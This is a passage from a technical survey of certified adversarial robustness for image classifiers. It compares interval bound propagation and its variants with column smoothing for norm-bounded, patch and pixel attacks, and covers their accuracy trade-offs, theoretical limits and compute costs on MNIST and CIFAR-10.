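| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 2.11% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 6.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 45.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 65.23% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the slow solver certified only half a percentage point more images than IBP. Even if every remaining image that survived the attack were robust, the robust images that IBP failed to certify would make up 3.2% of the test set. At 2/255, they made up at least 5.9%. The gap is smaller at the larger radius because wide ranges raise the training loss more there, so training pushes the weights harder towards values that give tight bounds.

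Mao and colleagues measured the same effect directly in small CIFAR-10 networks trained with IBP, where tightness rose with the training radius until it reached 0.98. Adversarial training, which trains on images altered by an attack and doesn't use bounds, hardly changed tightness. They also proved that in linear networks whose weights meet certain conditions, reducing the gap between the worst-case loss and the ordinary loss never lowers tightness.

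Training with more precise bounds often works no better than training with IBP. Gowal and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with an older method that computes tighter bounds. At 8/255, its verified error rate was 79.21%, compared with 67.96% for IBP. At 2/255, the two methods did equally well. The older method was too slow for their largest network, but IBP also did better at 8/255 when the networks were the same size. The likely reason is that more precise bounds make the loss harder to minimise, for which Mao and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Jovanović and colleagues.

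### What tight ranges cost in clean accuracy

On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues' IBP networks had a clean accuracy of 70.16% at 2/255 and 49.49% at 8/255. The same kinds of networks reached 83.34% with ordinary training, and the best unprotected networks of the time exceeded 95%.

Part of the explanation is that tight bounds restrict the weights. Mao and colleagues proved that, for a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if all routes from a given input to a given output push that output in the same direction. The tiny network does not meet this condition. Raising $x_2$ lowers $x_1 - x_2$ but raises $x_1 + x_2$, so the two routes from $x_2$ push the output in opposite directions.

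The rule also limits which functions such a network can compute. Suppose that none of its weights are zero, that brightening pixel 1 raises the scores of both "cat" and "dog", and that brightening pixel 2 raises the score of "cat". Then brightening pixel 2 cannot lower the score of "dog", although a useful classifier might need it to. With 10 inputs and 10 outputs, there are 100 such effects, and one can freely choose the direction of only 19.

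Training can avoid the restriction by setting weights to zero. This may be why Gowal and colleagues found that most first-layer weights in their IBP networks were close to zero. They concluded that IBP strongly limits the network's capacity.

Mao and colleagues compared several training methods on the same four-layer network architecture for CIFAR-10. COLT uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R adds them only as a mild penalty. The figures for both of these methods come from earlier publications.

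| Training | Radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
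| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises, but the effect on certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, IBP certifies about ten percentage points fewer images than COLT and IBP-R, so its very tight bounds are unnecessary when a slower, more precise verifier issues the certificates. At 8/255, IBP certifies the most images because the certificates it gains from tight bounds outweigh the accuracy it loses.

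Wider networks recover a little of the lost accuracy. Each extra layer multiplies the slack, while extra width increases it only with the square root of the number of units. When Mao and colleagues doubled the width of a seven-layer network at 2/255, plain IBP's certified accuracy rose from 55.85% to 56.18%. Adding layers raised certified accuracy on the training images only up to seven layers.

### What IBP can certify in principle

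These losses are not due to a general limit on what networks with tight bounds can represent. Baader and colleagues proved that some ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, with IBP ranges that are nearly exact on every box of inputs. So for any accurate and robust classifier, there is another network that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify. The theorem does not limit the size of this network or show how to train it. The proof builds the network from small bumps on a fine grid over all the input values, which is as impractical for images as the grid for Bernstein polynomials.

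Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to contradict this. It concerns three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with alternating labels. The regions around neighbouring points touch at a radius of 1, and an ordinary network can classify all three points robustly at every radius below that. But for every ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, IBP fails to certify at least one of the points at some radius below 1.

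The two theorems are compatible. For each radius below 1, the approximation theorem provides a network that IBP can certify, but no single network works for every radius up to the point where the regions touch. Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the poor accuracy of certified networks on CIFAR-10. That seems too strong, since those networks only have to work at one fixed radius, and a suitable network exists as long as the regions around differently labelled images stay apart.

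Their second theorem does apply at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. If the points are two units apart and their labels alternate, IBP cannot certify any such network at radius $\alpha$ on $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points. At a radius of 0.5, this rules out certification on nine or more points, however many hidden units the network has. A network with one hidden layer can still classify any number of these points if IBP does not have to certify it.

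Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied whether IBP training finds a certifiable network, for two-class problems and networks with one very wide hidden layer. If the radius is small enough, then with high probability the trained network classifies every training image correctly and IBP can certify each one. Above that radius, the proof gives no guarantee however wide the network is, whereas comparable results for ordinary training need only enough width. The allowed radius shrinks with the cube of the number of training images, so on CIFAR-10 it is probably far below the radii in use. The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy on new images.

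### Three ways to loosen the constraint

Most later methods keep IBP's bounds but reduce their influence on the weights. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares plain IBP with three of these methods.

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses IBP for the hidden layers and a tighter method called CROWN for the final scores. CROWN bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, so the bound remains a formula in the original inputs and opposite effects can cancel. In the tiny network, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is never above $0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1$, so the output is at most $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.1$, which is 1.3 when both inputs are 0.6. This removes half of IBP's error. As $\epsilon$ grows during training, the method gradually replaces the CROWN bounds with plain IBP bounds. The network therefore avoids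 IBP's loosest bounds at the start, when they do the most harm.

SABR, published by Müller and colleagues in 2023, applies IBP to only a small part of the allowed region. For each training image, an attack first finds an altered version with a high loss. SABR then places a small box around that version and computes the worst-case loss over the box. The method becomes ordinary IBP training if the box fills the whole region and adversarial training if it shrinks to a point. The resulting loss is not a valid bound for the whole region, but the certificates are still valid because a sound verifier issues them after training. Mao and colleagues found that tightness depends mainly on the size of the small box. In their four-layer comparison at 2/255, SABR had a tightness of 0.182, a clean accuracy of 75.6% and a certified accuracy of 57.7%, beating plain IBP on both accuracies. At 8/255, its tightness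 was 0.950 and its certified accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than IBP's.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, leaves the box at full size and gives it less weight. Its loss is

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}},$$

where $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is the loss on IBP's worst-case scores and $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on an image altered by an attack. Gowal and colleagues had mixed the IBP loss with the loss on the unaltered image. With the attack loss in its place, the network still learns to resist changes when $\alpha$ is small and IBP constrains the weights only lightly. The drawback is that fast bounds then certify fewer images. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained a published MTL-IBP setting at 2/255, CROWN certified 50.09% of the test images. The original publication reports 63.24% for that setting with complete verification.

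### Trade-off curves on CIFAR-10

All these methods have settings, such as $\kappa$, $\alpha$ or the size of SABR's box, that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Papers usually report a single setting, so a new method may look better only because its developers chose a different balance or tuned it more.

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, drew whole curves by varying $\kappa$. They also proposed training on each image at the largest radius IBP can currently certify for it, instead of one radius for all images. On CIFAR-10 at a clean accuracy of 75%, this doubled the average certified radius compared with plain IBP. With a well-chosen $\kappa$, plain IBP came close to SABR. However, they verified every network with IBP, which puts SABR at a disadvantage because its bounds are looser.

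Kaulen and colleagues compared the methods more systematically. For each method and radius, they used an automated search to train 300 versions of a standard seven-layer network with different settings. The aim was to find versions whose clean accuracy could not be improved without lowering certified accuracy, or the reverse. These versions form the method's trade-off curve. To save time, they estimated certified accuracy with fast bounds during the search, then checked a selection of the best versions with a complete verifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

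The table shows two settings per method, which Kaulen and colleagues chose from these curves to compare with published results. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Radius | Method | Setting with higher clean accuracy | Setting with higher certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 71.40% / 55.54% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 76.78% / 59.86% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
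| 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% / 64.11% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.95% / 63.99% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 52.59% / 35.09% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 55.11% / 33.77% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 56.06% / 34.26% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 55.29% / 34.49% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

At 2/255, the newer methods are clearly better. SABR and MTL-IBP certify over eight percentage points more images than plain IBP and also have much higher clean accuracy. At 8/255, all certified accuracies are within 1.6 points of one another. Plain IBP has the highest, but it leads MTL-IBP by only 0.08 points, far below the 0.5 points Kaulen and colleagues require to call a difference significant. The newer methods' clean accuracy is still a few points higher in these settings. Across the full curves at this radius, however, Kaulen and colleagues describe IBP and CROWN-IBP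 as ahead where clean accuracy is high, though they too consider the differences modest.

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of the test images at 8/255, which is 3.3 points below the best figure in the table. At 2/255, the best certified accuracy they listed was 53.89%, from the older method with tighter bounds, and the best in the table is 64.54%. Network designs and verifiers also improved over these eight years, so not all of the gain comes from the training methods.

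Better tuning accounts for some of the improvement. The original CROWN-IBP paper reports a clean accuracy of 71.52% and a certified accuracy of 53.97% at 2/255, about five and six points below the tuned version, respectively. In the tuning search, shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss was important for a good trade-off with both IBP and CROWN-IBP, although work after the original paper had dropped this step as unnecessary. The "plain" IBP in this comparison also differs slightly from the 2018 method because it includes later improvements, such as a special choice of starting weights.

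All the figures in the table are probably too high. Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by their results on the test images, which they say is common in this field, to make their numbers comparable with earlier ones. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search, using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings and the test images only for the final measurement. Every method's curve was worse at 2/255, and nearly all the results were worse at 8/255. Setting those training images aside may also have left fewer for training, which could explain part of the drop. The search trained each version only once, so some settings may also have been selected because of a lucky run.

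## Interval bounds for patches and the first direct comparison

Chiang and colleagues use interval bounds to check each patch position separately. A single set of ranges covering all positions would have to let every pixel vary from 0 to 1, since any pixel may lie under the patch. Those ranges would include every possible image, so only a classifier that always gives the same answer could pass the check.

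### One position at a time

For a given position, each covered pixel ranges from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its actual value as both its lower and its upper bound. These ranges describe exactly the images an attacker can make at that position, so all the slack comes from the layers that follow. The usual interval rules then give, for each rival class $c$, a lower bound $\underline{m}_c(l)$ on the true class's lead when the patch is at position $l$. Chiang and colleagues keep the worst bound over all positions:

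$$\underline{m}_c = \min_{l}\; \underline{m}_c(l).$$

The image gets a certificate if this worst lead is positive for every rival. In an imaginary example with three positions and two rivals, it does:

| Patch position | Lead over "dog" | Lead over "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Right | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Worst | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Training computes the loss from the bottom row, which no single position produces. This loss is $\ln(1+e^{-0.3}+e^{-0.4}) = 0.88$, whereas the middle position, the worst of the three, gives 0.67. The network therefore trains against an attacker slightly stronger than any real one.

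As in ordinary IBP training, the ranges start with zero width and grow gradually. Chiang and colleagues left out the loss on the unaltered image because including it did not raise certified accuracy.

An $m$ by $m$ patch has $(w-m+1)^2$ positions on a square image $w$ pixels wide. A 5 by 5 patch has 576 positions on an MNIST image and 784 on a CIFAR-10 image. A 42 by 42 patch has 33,489 on a 224 by 224 image. Each position needs its own pass through the network, so training on all of them requires that many passes for every image in every round.

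### Training on fewer positions

Chiang and colleagues tried three shortcuts:

- **Random positions.** Each training step uses a few positions chosen at random and takes the worst lead among them.
- **Guided positions.** Each class has only one worst position, so with ten classes at most ten positions determine the loss. A second network, a U-Net, predicts the lead for every position and class, and the method draws one position per class, favouring those with a low predicted lead. The U-Net then learns from the leads that IBP computes at these positions.
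- **Pooled bounds.** After the first layer, the method merges the ranges for neighbouring positions into one wider set, which takes the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound for each unit. The later layers then process fewer sets of ranges.

The table compares these shortcuts on a small network with four convolutional layers and a 5 by 5 patch. Each cell gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

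| Positions used in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59.7% (90.0%) | 25.0% (34.0%) |
| All, pooled in groups of 4 | 54.2% (85.2%) | 24.2% (32.4%) |
| All, pooled in groups of 16 | 38.3% (70.4%) | 20.6% (28.3%) |
| 10 guided | 53.2% (94.0%) | 23.0% (36.1%) |
| 10 random | 50.4% (94.7%) | 21.9% (38.4%) |
| 1 random | 24.8% (96.8%) | 11.0% (42.7%) |

Using fewer positions lowers certified accuracy but raises clean accuracy, because the training constrains the network less. Pooling lowers both, probably because the merged ranges include images that no single patch could produce.

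Using one random position per step worked far worse for a fully connected network, which certified only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 images. This is probably because a fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel. A convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so narrowing the ranges at one position probably also narrows them at others.

These shortcuts don't weaken the certificate, because certification still checks every position. They also made it practical to train a much larger network, with five wide convolutional layers and 17 million parameters. Training it on all positions would have taken almost 15 days. With 20 random positions per step, it certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 25.0% for the best small network trained on all positions. Guided positions had no clear advantage here, reaching 29.6% with the same number of positions.

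### The results side by side

Levine and Feizi compared column smoothing with these results for 5 by 5 patches. They took the IBP figures from Chiang and colleagues rather than retraining the networks. Each cell again gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Patch IBP | Column smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.44% (96.54%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.58% (83.82%) |

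IBP's certified accuracy is 8 percentage points higher on MNIST, while column smoothing's is 27 points higher on CIFAR-10. Column smoothing has higher clean accuracy on both datasets.

The large gap on CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from the difference in clean accuracy. IBP certifies 63% of the images it classifies correctly, and column smoothing certifies 69%. If IBP had matched column smoothing's clean accuracy at the same 63% rate, its certified accuracy would have been about 53%. On MNIST, where both methods classify most digits correctly, IBP certifies 66% of its correct answers and column smoothing 54%.

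### Why the order reverses

Column smoothing does worse on MNIST partly because many bands of a digit image are blank. Letting the base classifier abstain stops these bands from voting for wrong classes, but it adds no votes for the right class. An upright "1" that is 4 pixels wide appears in only 5 of the 28 bands of width 2. A certificate against a 5 by 5 patch needs a lead of 12 votes, so the digit cannot be certified if all the blank bands abstain. Neither paper reports results by digit, so how often this happens is unknown.

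IBP's weak results on CIFAR-10 start with the low clean accuracy of the networks. With ordinary training, the small networks that Chiang and colleagues could train on all patch positions reach 98.5% clean accuracy on MNIST, but only about 66% on CIFAR-10. After patch training, the four-layer network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was just 33.9%. An attack on 400 random images reduced its accuracy to 29.1%, and IBP certified 24.9%. Loose bounds can therefore explain a loss of only about 4 points, while making the network certifiable lowered its clean accuracy by more than 30. The large network can reach about 89% clean accuracy, but its certifiable version reached 47.8%.

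A likely reason is that the covered pixels have such wide ranges. A range from 0 to 1 has a half-width of 0.5, about sixteen times that of an L-infinity change of 8/255, so training may have to restrict the weights severely to keep the ranges in later layers narrow. Neither paper measured this effect for patches, but the results for different networks are consistent with it. Adding layers widens the intervals, and on MNIST the best IBP network had only one hidden layer. CIFAR-10 is harder and needed more depth, with certified accuracy rising from 18.8% with one hidden layer to 22.3% with two convolutional layers and 25.0% with four.

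Column smoothing avoids this conflict, since its base classifier, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, needs no bounds.

### Whether the comparison is fair

On MNIST, both methods used small networks, so the comparison is reasonably fair. It slightly understates IBP's lead, because IBP's 60.4% is an average over three networks, the best of which certified 61.97%.

On CIFAR-10, the networks differ more in design than in size. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, fewer than the largest IBP network, but it is much deeper and has skip connections. Being able to use such a network is an advantage of smoothing itself.

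Levine and Feizi measured the final accuracy on images they had not used for tuning. The IBP figure of 30.3% comes from the best of four versions of the large network, but picking the best made little difference, because the lowest certified accuracy among the four was 29.0%.

Both papers date from 2020, but Levine and Feizi knew the IBP results and set out to improve on them, while Chiang and colleagues had no earlier patch certificate to build on. IBP training has since improved by up to 11 points for L-infinity changes on CIFAR-10. A similar gain for patches would still leave IBP well short of 57.58%, and voting methods have improved too. The CIFAR-10 result therefore looks secure, while the MNIST result mainly shows that bands work poorly on small, centred digits.

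### Other patch shapes

Patch IBP can certify against patches of any shape, because only the choice of which pixels range from 0 to 1 has to change. Chiang and colleagues trained networks on square patches and tested them against four other shapes without retraining. These shapes had the same number of pixels as the square, except for some rectangles, which had slightly more. For rectangles, the table gives the worst result over several proportions.

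| Shape, about 25 pixels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 59.7% | 30.3% |
| Parallelogram | 55.2% | 30.7% |
| Diamond | 53.6% | 30.1% |
| Rectangle | 50.9% | 25.1% |
| Line | 32.4% | 29.0% |

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy falls by 1.3 points for lines and 5.2 for rectangles, and hardly changes for the other two shapes. Chiang and colleagues call this transfer surprisingly good, but on MNIST certified accuracy falls by 27 points for lines. The drop may be larger there because a long line can cross a whole digit.

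A column vote also covers other shapes, but the lead it requires depends on their width, whereas IBP has no such preferred direction. A 25-pixel diamond is 7 pixels wide, so with bands of width 4 it touches 10 bands instead of the square's 8, and the required lead rises from 16 votes to 20. A vertical line one pixel wide touches only 4 bands, so it is easier to certify against than the square. A horizontal line of 25 pixels touches too many bands for any certificate.

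### Scattered pixels

IBP can also certify against an attacker who changes any $k$ pixels, anywhere in the image. There are too many combinations to check separately, so Chiang and colleagues changed the bound for the first layer. If every input lies between 0 and 1, changing one input moves a first-layer unit by at most the absolute value of the weight connecting them. Changing $k$ inputs moves the unit by at most the sum of its $k$ largest weights, ignoring signs. For example, a unit with weights of 0.5, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 can move by at most 0.9 when $k=2$. The later layers use the ordinary interval rules.

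The bound is loose because it lets the attacker choose a different set of $k$ pixels for every unit. It is loosest for convolutional networks, since each of their first-layer units takes input from only a small window. With a 3 by 3 window on a grey image and $k$ of at least 9, the bound would treat every pixel as changeable. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the windows to 11 by 11 on CIFAR-10, but a fully connected network still certified 25.6% of images at $k=10$, compared with 13.8% for the convolutional one.

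They compared the fully connected networks with the randomised ablation that Levine and Feizi had developed for L0 attacks:

| Dataset | Pixels changed | IBP | Randomised ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 96.0% (98.4%) | 90.3% (96.7%) |
| MNIST | 4 | 90.8% (97.8%) | 79.1% (96.7%) |
| MNIST | 10 | 86.8% (95.2%) | 29.2% (96.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 40.0% (48.4%) | 68.6% (78.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 31.2% (42.2%) | 61.3% (78.3%) |
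| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 25.6% (37.0%) | 45.0% (78.3%) |

The order reverses between the datasets, as it does for patches. The comparison favours IBP in one respect, because IBP apparently used a separate network for each attack size, given that its clean accuracy changes with $k$, while a single ablation model handled all three. On the other hand, ablation used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its certificates are only probabilistic.

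The CIFAR-10 figures may overstate IBP's performance in another way. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, point out that the first-layer bound assumes a single number per pixel. A colour pixel has three, so if $k$ counted numbers rather than pixels, $k=10$ would allow the attacker to recolour only three whole pixels, while ablation's figures allow ten. Correcting for this could only increase ablation's lead.

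### Later work with bounds

Interval bounds continued to perform worse than voting against patches on CIFAR-10. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) reports about 60% certified and 86% clean accuracy for 5 by 5 patches, using a network that votes over small regions of the image. Like IBP training, its training directly optimises certified accuracy, but it does so for patches of varying size and proportions rather than one size, and it does not propagate intervals. *PatchCleanser* (2021) criticises patch IBP as computationally demanding to train and unable to scale to large models or high-resolution images.

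Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, tested whether networks trained with interval bounds for changes bounded by a norm also resist patches. They certified against 2 by 2 patches with the position-by-position method. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for L-infinity or L2 changes alone certified 0.0% of images, and the best network trained for both certified 16.0%. The large network that Chiang and colleagues had trained on 2 by 2 patches certified 51.9%. Evidently, a network with tight ranges for small changes to every pixel may not have them when a few pixels can take any value. On MNIST, where the usual L-infinity radii are much larger, the network trained for L-infinity changes certified 68.9% without training on patches.

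Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended the $k$-pixel bound to colour images and combined it with linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals. Used alone on networks not trained for such bounds, the combined bound often failed even for a single changed pixel. On a CIFAR-10 network, it certified none of 61 images that a complete verifier had shown to be robust. But when used inside a complete verifier that splits the problem into smaller sets of pixels, it made the hardest cases about three times faster on average.

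*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach by branching on how many of the changed pixels lie in a chosen part of the image. With five changed pixels, its verifier settled 641 of 740 cases on small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, compared with 375 for the strongest earlier tool. These cases exclude images with a known adversarial example, so the success rate is not a certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the verifier certified four of ten images with three changed pixels. The verified network needs one run per prediction, whereas ablation needs many, but verification can take up to half an hour per image.

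Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, handle all patch positions in a single optimisation problem instead of checking each one separately. They divide the image into fixed groups of four pixels and let the attacker change $k$ groups, each by an L2 distance of at most $\epsilon$. Their relaxation limits only the total change over all groups, to $k\epsilon$, so it covers every choice of groups. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the method verified 91% of 100 images for $k=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, compared with at most 70% for general-purpose verifiers.

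This is a much weaker threat than an ordinary patch. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the attacker can change one pixel by 0.1 or four by 0.05 each, and a real 2 by 2 patch could straddle four groups. Each check also considered only one wrong class. A single group has only 196 possible positions, which can be checked one by one, so the relaxation is more valuable for several groups at once. For ten groups, there are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ combinations, and the method still verified 80% of the images.

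## What training and certification cost

Training a certified classifier, running it on every new image and computing its certificates all take computing time. Each network is trained once but makes predictions for as long as it is in use. Most users need certificates only once, for a test set, because a certificate on a new image is no evidence that the image is unaltered.

IBP's reputation for heavy computation comes mainly from its patch version. The table lists the number of network passes per image, where a pass is one run of the network on one input.

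| Method | Passes for a prediction | Passes for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, L-infinity | 1 | about 2 |
| IBP, 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10 | 1 | about 1,568 (2 for each of 784 positions) |
| Column smoothing on CIFAR-10 | 32 | the same 32 |
| Block smoothing on CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | the same 1,024 |
| DSSN at its highest tested noise | 3,091 | the same 3,091 |
| Sampled smoothing | 100 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

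An IBP network needs the least computation to make a prediction because, once trained, it runs like any other network. A smoothed classifier has to collect votes for every prediction. But when it counts them exactly, the same votes also give the certificate, so certification takes almost no extra computation.

### Training against L-infinity changes

Computing interval bounds takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. Gowal and colleagues timed four training methods on their small MNIST network, using one Titan Xp GPU.

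| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 1 |
| IBP | 3.5 | 2.3 times |
| Adversarial, with seven attack steps | 8.5 | 5.7 times |
| Earlier convex method | about 120 | 80 times |

IBP took less than half as long as adversarial training, which provides no certificates. Adversarial training is slower because it searches for an adversarial image before every update, and each step of the search needs a forward and backward pass through the network. The convex method's 80-fold increase in computation explains why Gowal and colleagues could not use its tighter bounds on their largest network.

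IBP also needs enough epochs to increase the perturbation radius gradually. Early versions used hundreds of epochs for this alone, but better starting weights and an extra penalty on wide bounds later shortened this phase. Kaulen and colleagues trained for 70 epochs on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs at a radius of 2/255 and 260 at 8/255. Smoothing can also require long training. Levine and Feizi trained the base classifier for column smoothing for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10.

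### The cost of tuning

A single IBP training run thus takes fairly little compute, but finding good settings takes many runs. Kaulen and colleagues trained 300 versions for each method and radius, in three searches of 100 trials each. The table gives the hours for this tuning and for the complete verification of one selected version, both on one H100, a much newer GPU than the other studies used.

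| Method | Tuning, 2/255 | Verifying one network, 2/255 | Tuning, 8/255 | Verifying one network, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96 | 21 | 159 | 38 |
| CROWN-IBP | 318 | 75 | 457 | 25 |
| SABR | 227 | 145 | 297 | 43 |
| MTL-IBP | 237 | 131 | 340 | 33 |

Tuning plain IBP at 2/255 takes about 19 minutes per trial, including a quick estimate of certified accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP take more than twice as long because they run an attack as well as computing bounds. CROWN-IBP takes longest because its bounds are more complicated. Larger networks also take longer to tune. Doubling the network's width raised plain IBP's tuning time at 2/255 from 96 to 164 hours.

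The budget of 300 trials is close to the maximum of 250 in an earlier benchmark. Halving the 300-trial budget often gave nearly the same trade-off curve, but in some cases important improvements appeared only in the last quarter of the search.

Smoothing also needs tuning, though column smoothing has few settings to try. Levine and Feizi tested 11 band widths on CIFAR-10. Training a network for each width would take about 28 GPU-hours on their older hardware, at 2.5 GPU-hours per network. The voting threshold needs no extra training, since it only changes how the method counts the network's scores.

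### Training against patches

The usual evidence that IBP takes a lot of compute is Levine and Feizi's 2020 comparison of defences against patch attacks. They report 8.4 GPU-hours for IBP on MNIST and 15.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.0 and 2.5 for column smoothing, all on NVIDIA 2080 Ti GPUs.

The MNIST figure for IBP is probably too low. Chiang and colleagues used four GPUs at once to train on all patch positions, and say they multiplied the training times by four. Their detailed results for the three MNIST networks average 33.6 hours, exactly four times the 8.4 hours in their summary, so the summary figure seems to be the elapsed time on four GPUs. The CIFAR-10 figure does not have this problem, because they trained that network on 20 random positions with a single GPU.

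The compute required depends heavily on the network and on how many patch positions each training step uses. The table shows GPU-hours for 5 by 5 patches.

| Network | Positions per step | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | All | 7.2 | 28.4 |
| One hidden layer | 10 guided | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| One hidden layer | 10 random | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Two convolutional layers | All | 28.4 | 34.8 |
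| Four convolutional layers | All | 65.2 | 74.4 |
| Four convolutional layers | 10 guided | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Four convolutional layers | 10 random | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Five wide convolutional layers | 10 random | – | 9.4 |
| Five wide convolutional layers | 10 guided | – | 12.4 |
| Five wide convolutional layers | 20 random | – | 15.4 |
| Five wide convolutional layers | 20 guided | – | 23.8 |
| Five wide convolutional layers | All | – | about 1,440 (estimate) |

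The last row comes from Chiang and colleagues' estimate of 15 days, or about 360 hours. The other all-position times listed beside it are elapsed times on four GPUs, so the total was probably about 1,440 GPU-hours.

Training time depends mostly on the number of patch positions used. On CIFAR-10, training the four-layer network on all 784 positions of a 5 by 5 patch took 74 times as long as training it on 10 random ones. Smaller patches take longer to train against because they fit into the image in more places. A 2 by 2 patch has 961 positions, 23% more than a 5 by 5 patch, and training the same network on all of them took 21% longer.

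Pooling, which merges the bounds of neighbouring positions after the first layer, saved much less time than skipping positions. If the pooled runs used the same four GPUs, pooling saved 22% to 27% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 29% to 37% on MNIST. Guided positions are slower than random ones because the method must also train and run the U-Net that chooses them. With ten positions on CIFAR-10, this added about three hours for both the four-layer and the five-layer network.

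Patch IBP can take less time to train than column smoothing. With 10 random positions, the four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 in 1.0 GPU-hour, less than half the time for column smoothing. But it certified only 21.9% of the images, compared with 57.58% for column smoothing. Longer training improved IBP's results on CIFAR-10, but they remained far below those of column smoothing.

On MNIST, IBP can reach nearly the same accuracy as column smoothing in less time. The IBP network with one hidden layer and 10 random positions trained in 0.2 GPU-hours and had a clean accuracy of 96.40% and a certified accuracy of 52.30%. Column smoothing took 1.0 GPU-hour to reach 96.54% and 52.44%. With much longer training, IBP reached a higher certified accuracy on MNIST than column smoothing ever did.

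### Why smoothing trains like an ordinary network

In column smoothing, each training step runs the base classifier on one randomly chosen copy of each image in the batch, rather than all 32, and applies an ordinary loss to the output. Each image therefore needs one forward and one backward pass per epoch, as for any classifier. Over 350 epochs, the network still trains on each image about 11 times with each band position.

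Training IBP on a random selection of patch positions weakens the training, because the loss should reflect the worst position and the selection often misses it. Finding the worst position requires bounds for all of them. A smoothing method does not need to find a worst copy, because its proof counts votes and assumes the attacker can change every vote within reach.

Smoothing also requires less training when the patch size changes, because the same base classifier works for many sizes. A patch IBP network can be checked against other sizes too, but its training tightens the interval bounds for one size.

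### Paying with every prediction

Column smoothing moves much of the computation from training to prediction. Levine and Feizi measured the following times for prediction and certification together, again on 2080 Ti GPUs.

| Method | Dataset | GPU-seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing | MNIST | 0.00132 |
| Block smoothing | MNIST | 0.00962 |
| Column smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.00616 |
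| Block smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.170 |
| Column smoothing | ImageNet | 2.49 |

On CIFAR-10, blocks take 28 times as long as columns, close to the 32-fold difference in the number of copies. ImageNet is slower partly because its pictures are 224 pixels wide, which gives 224 column positions instead of 32. Each copy also takes nearly 60 times as long, because it is larger and goes through a deeper network, ResNet-50.

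How many predictions does it take before the savings in training are gone? On CIFAR-10, column smoothing saves $15.4 - 2.5 = 12.9$ GPU-hours, or 46,440 GPU-seconds. Dividing this by the cost of a prediction gives

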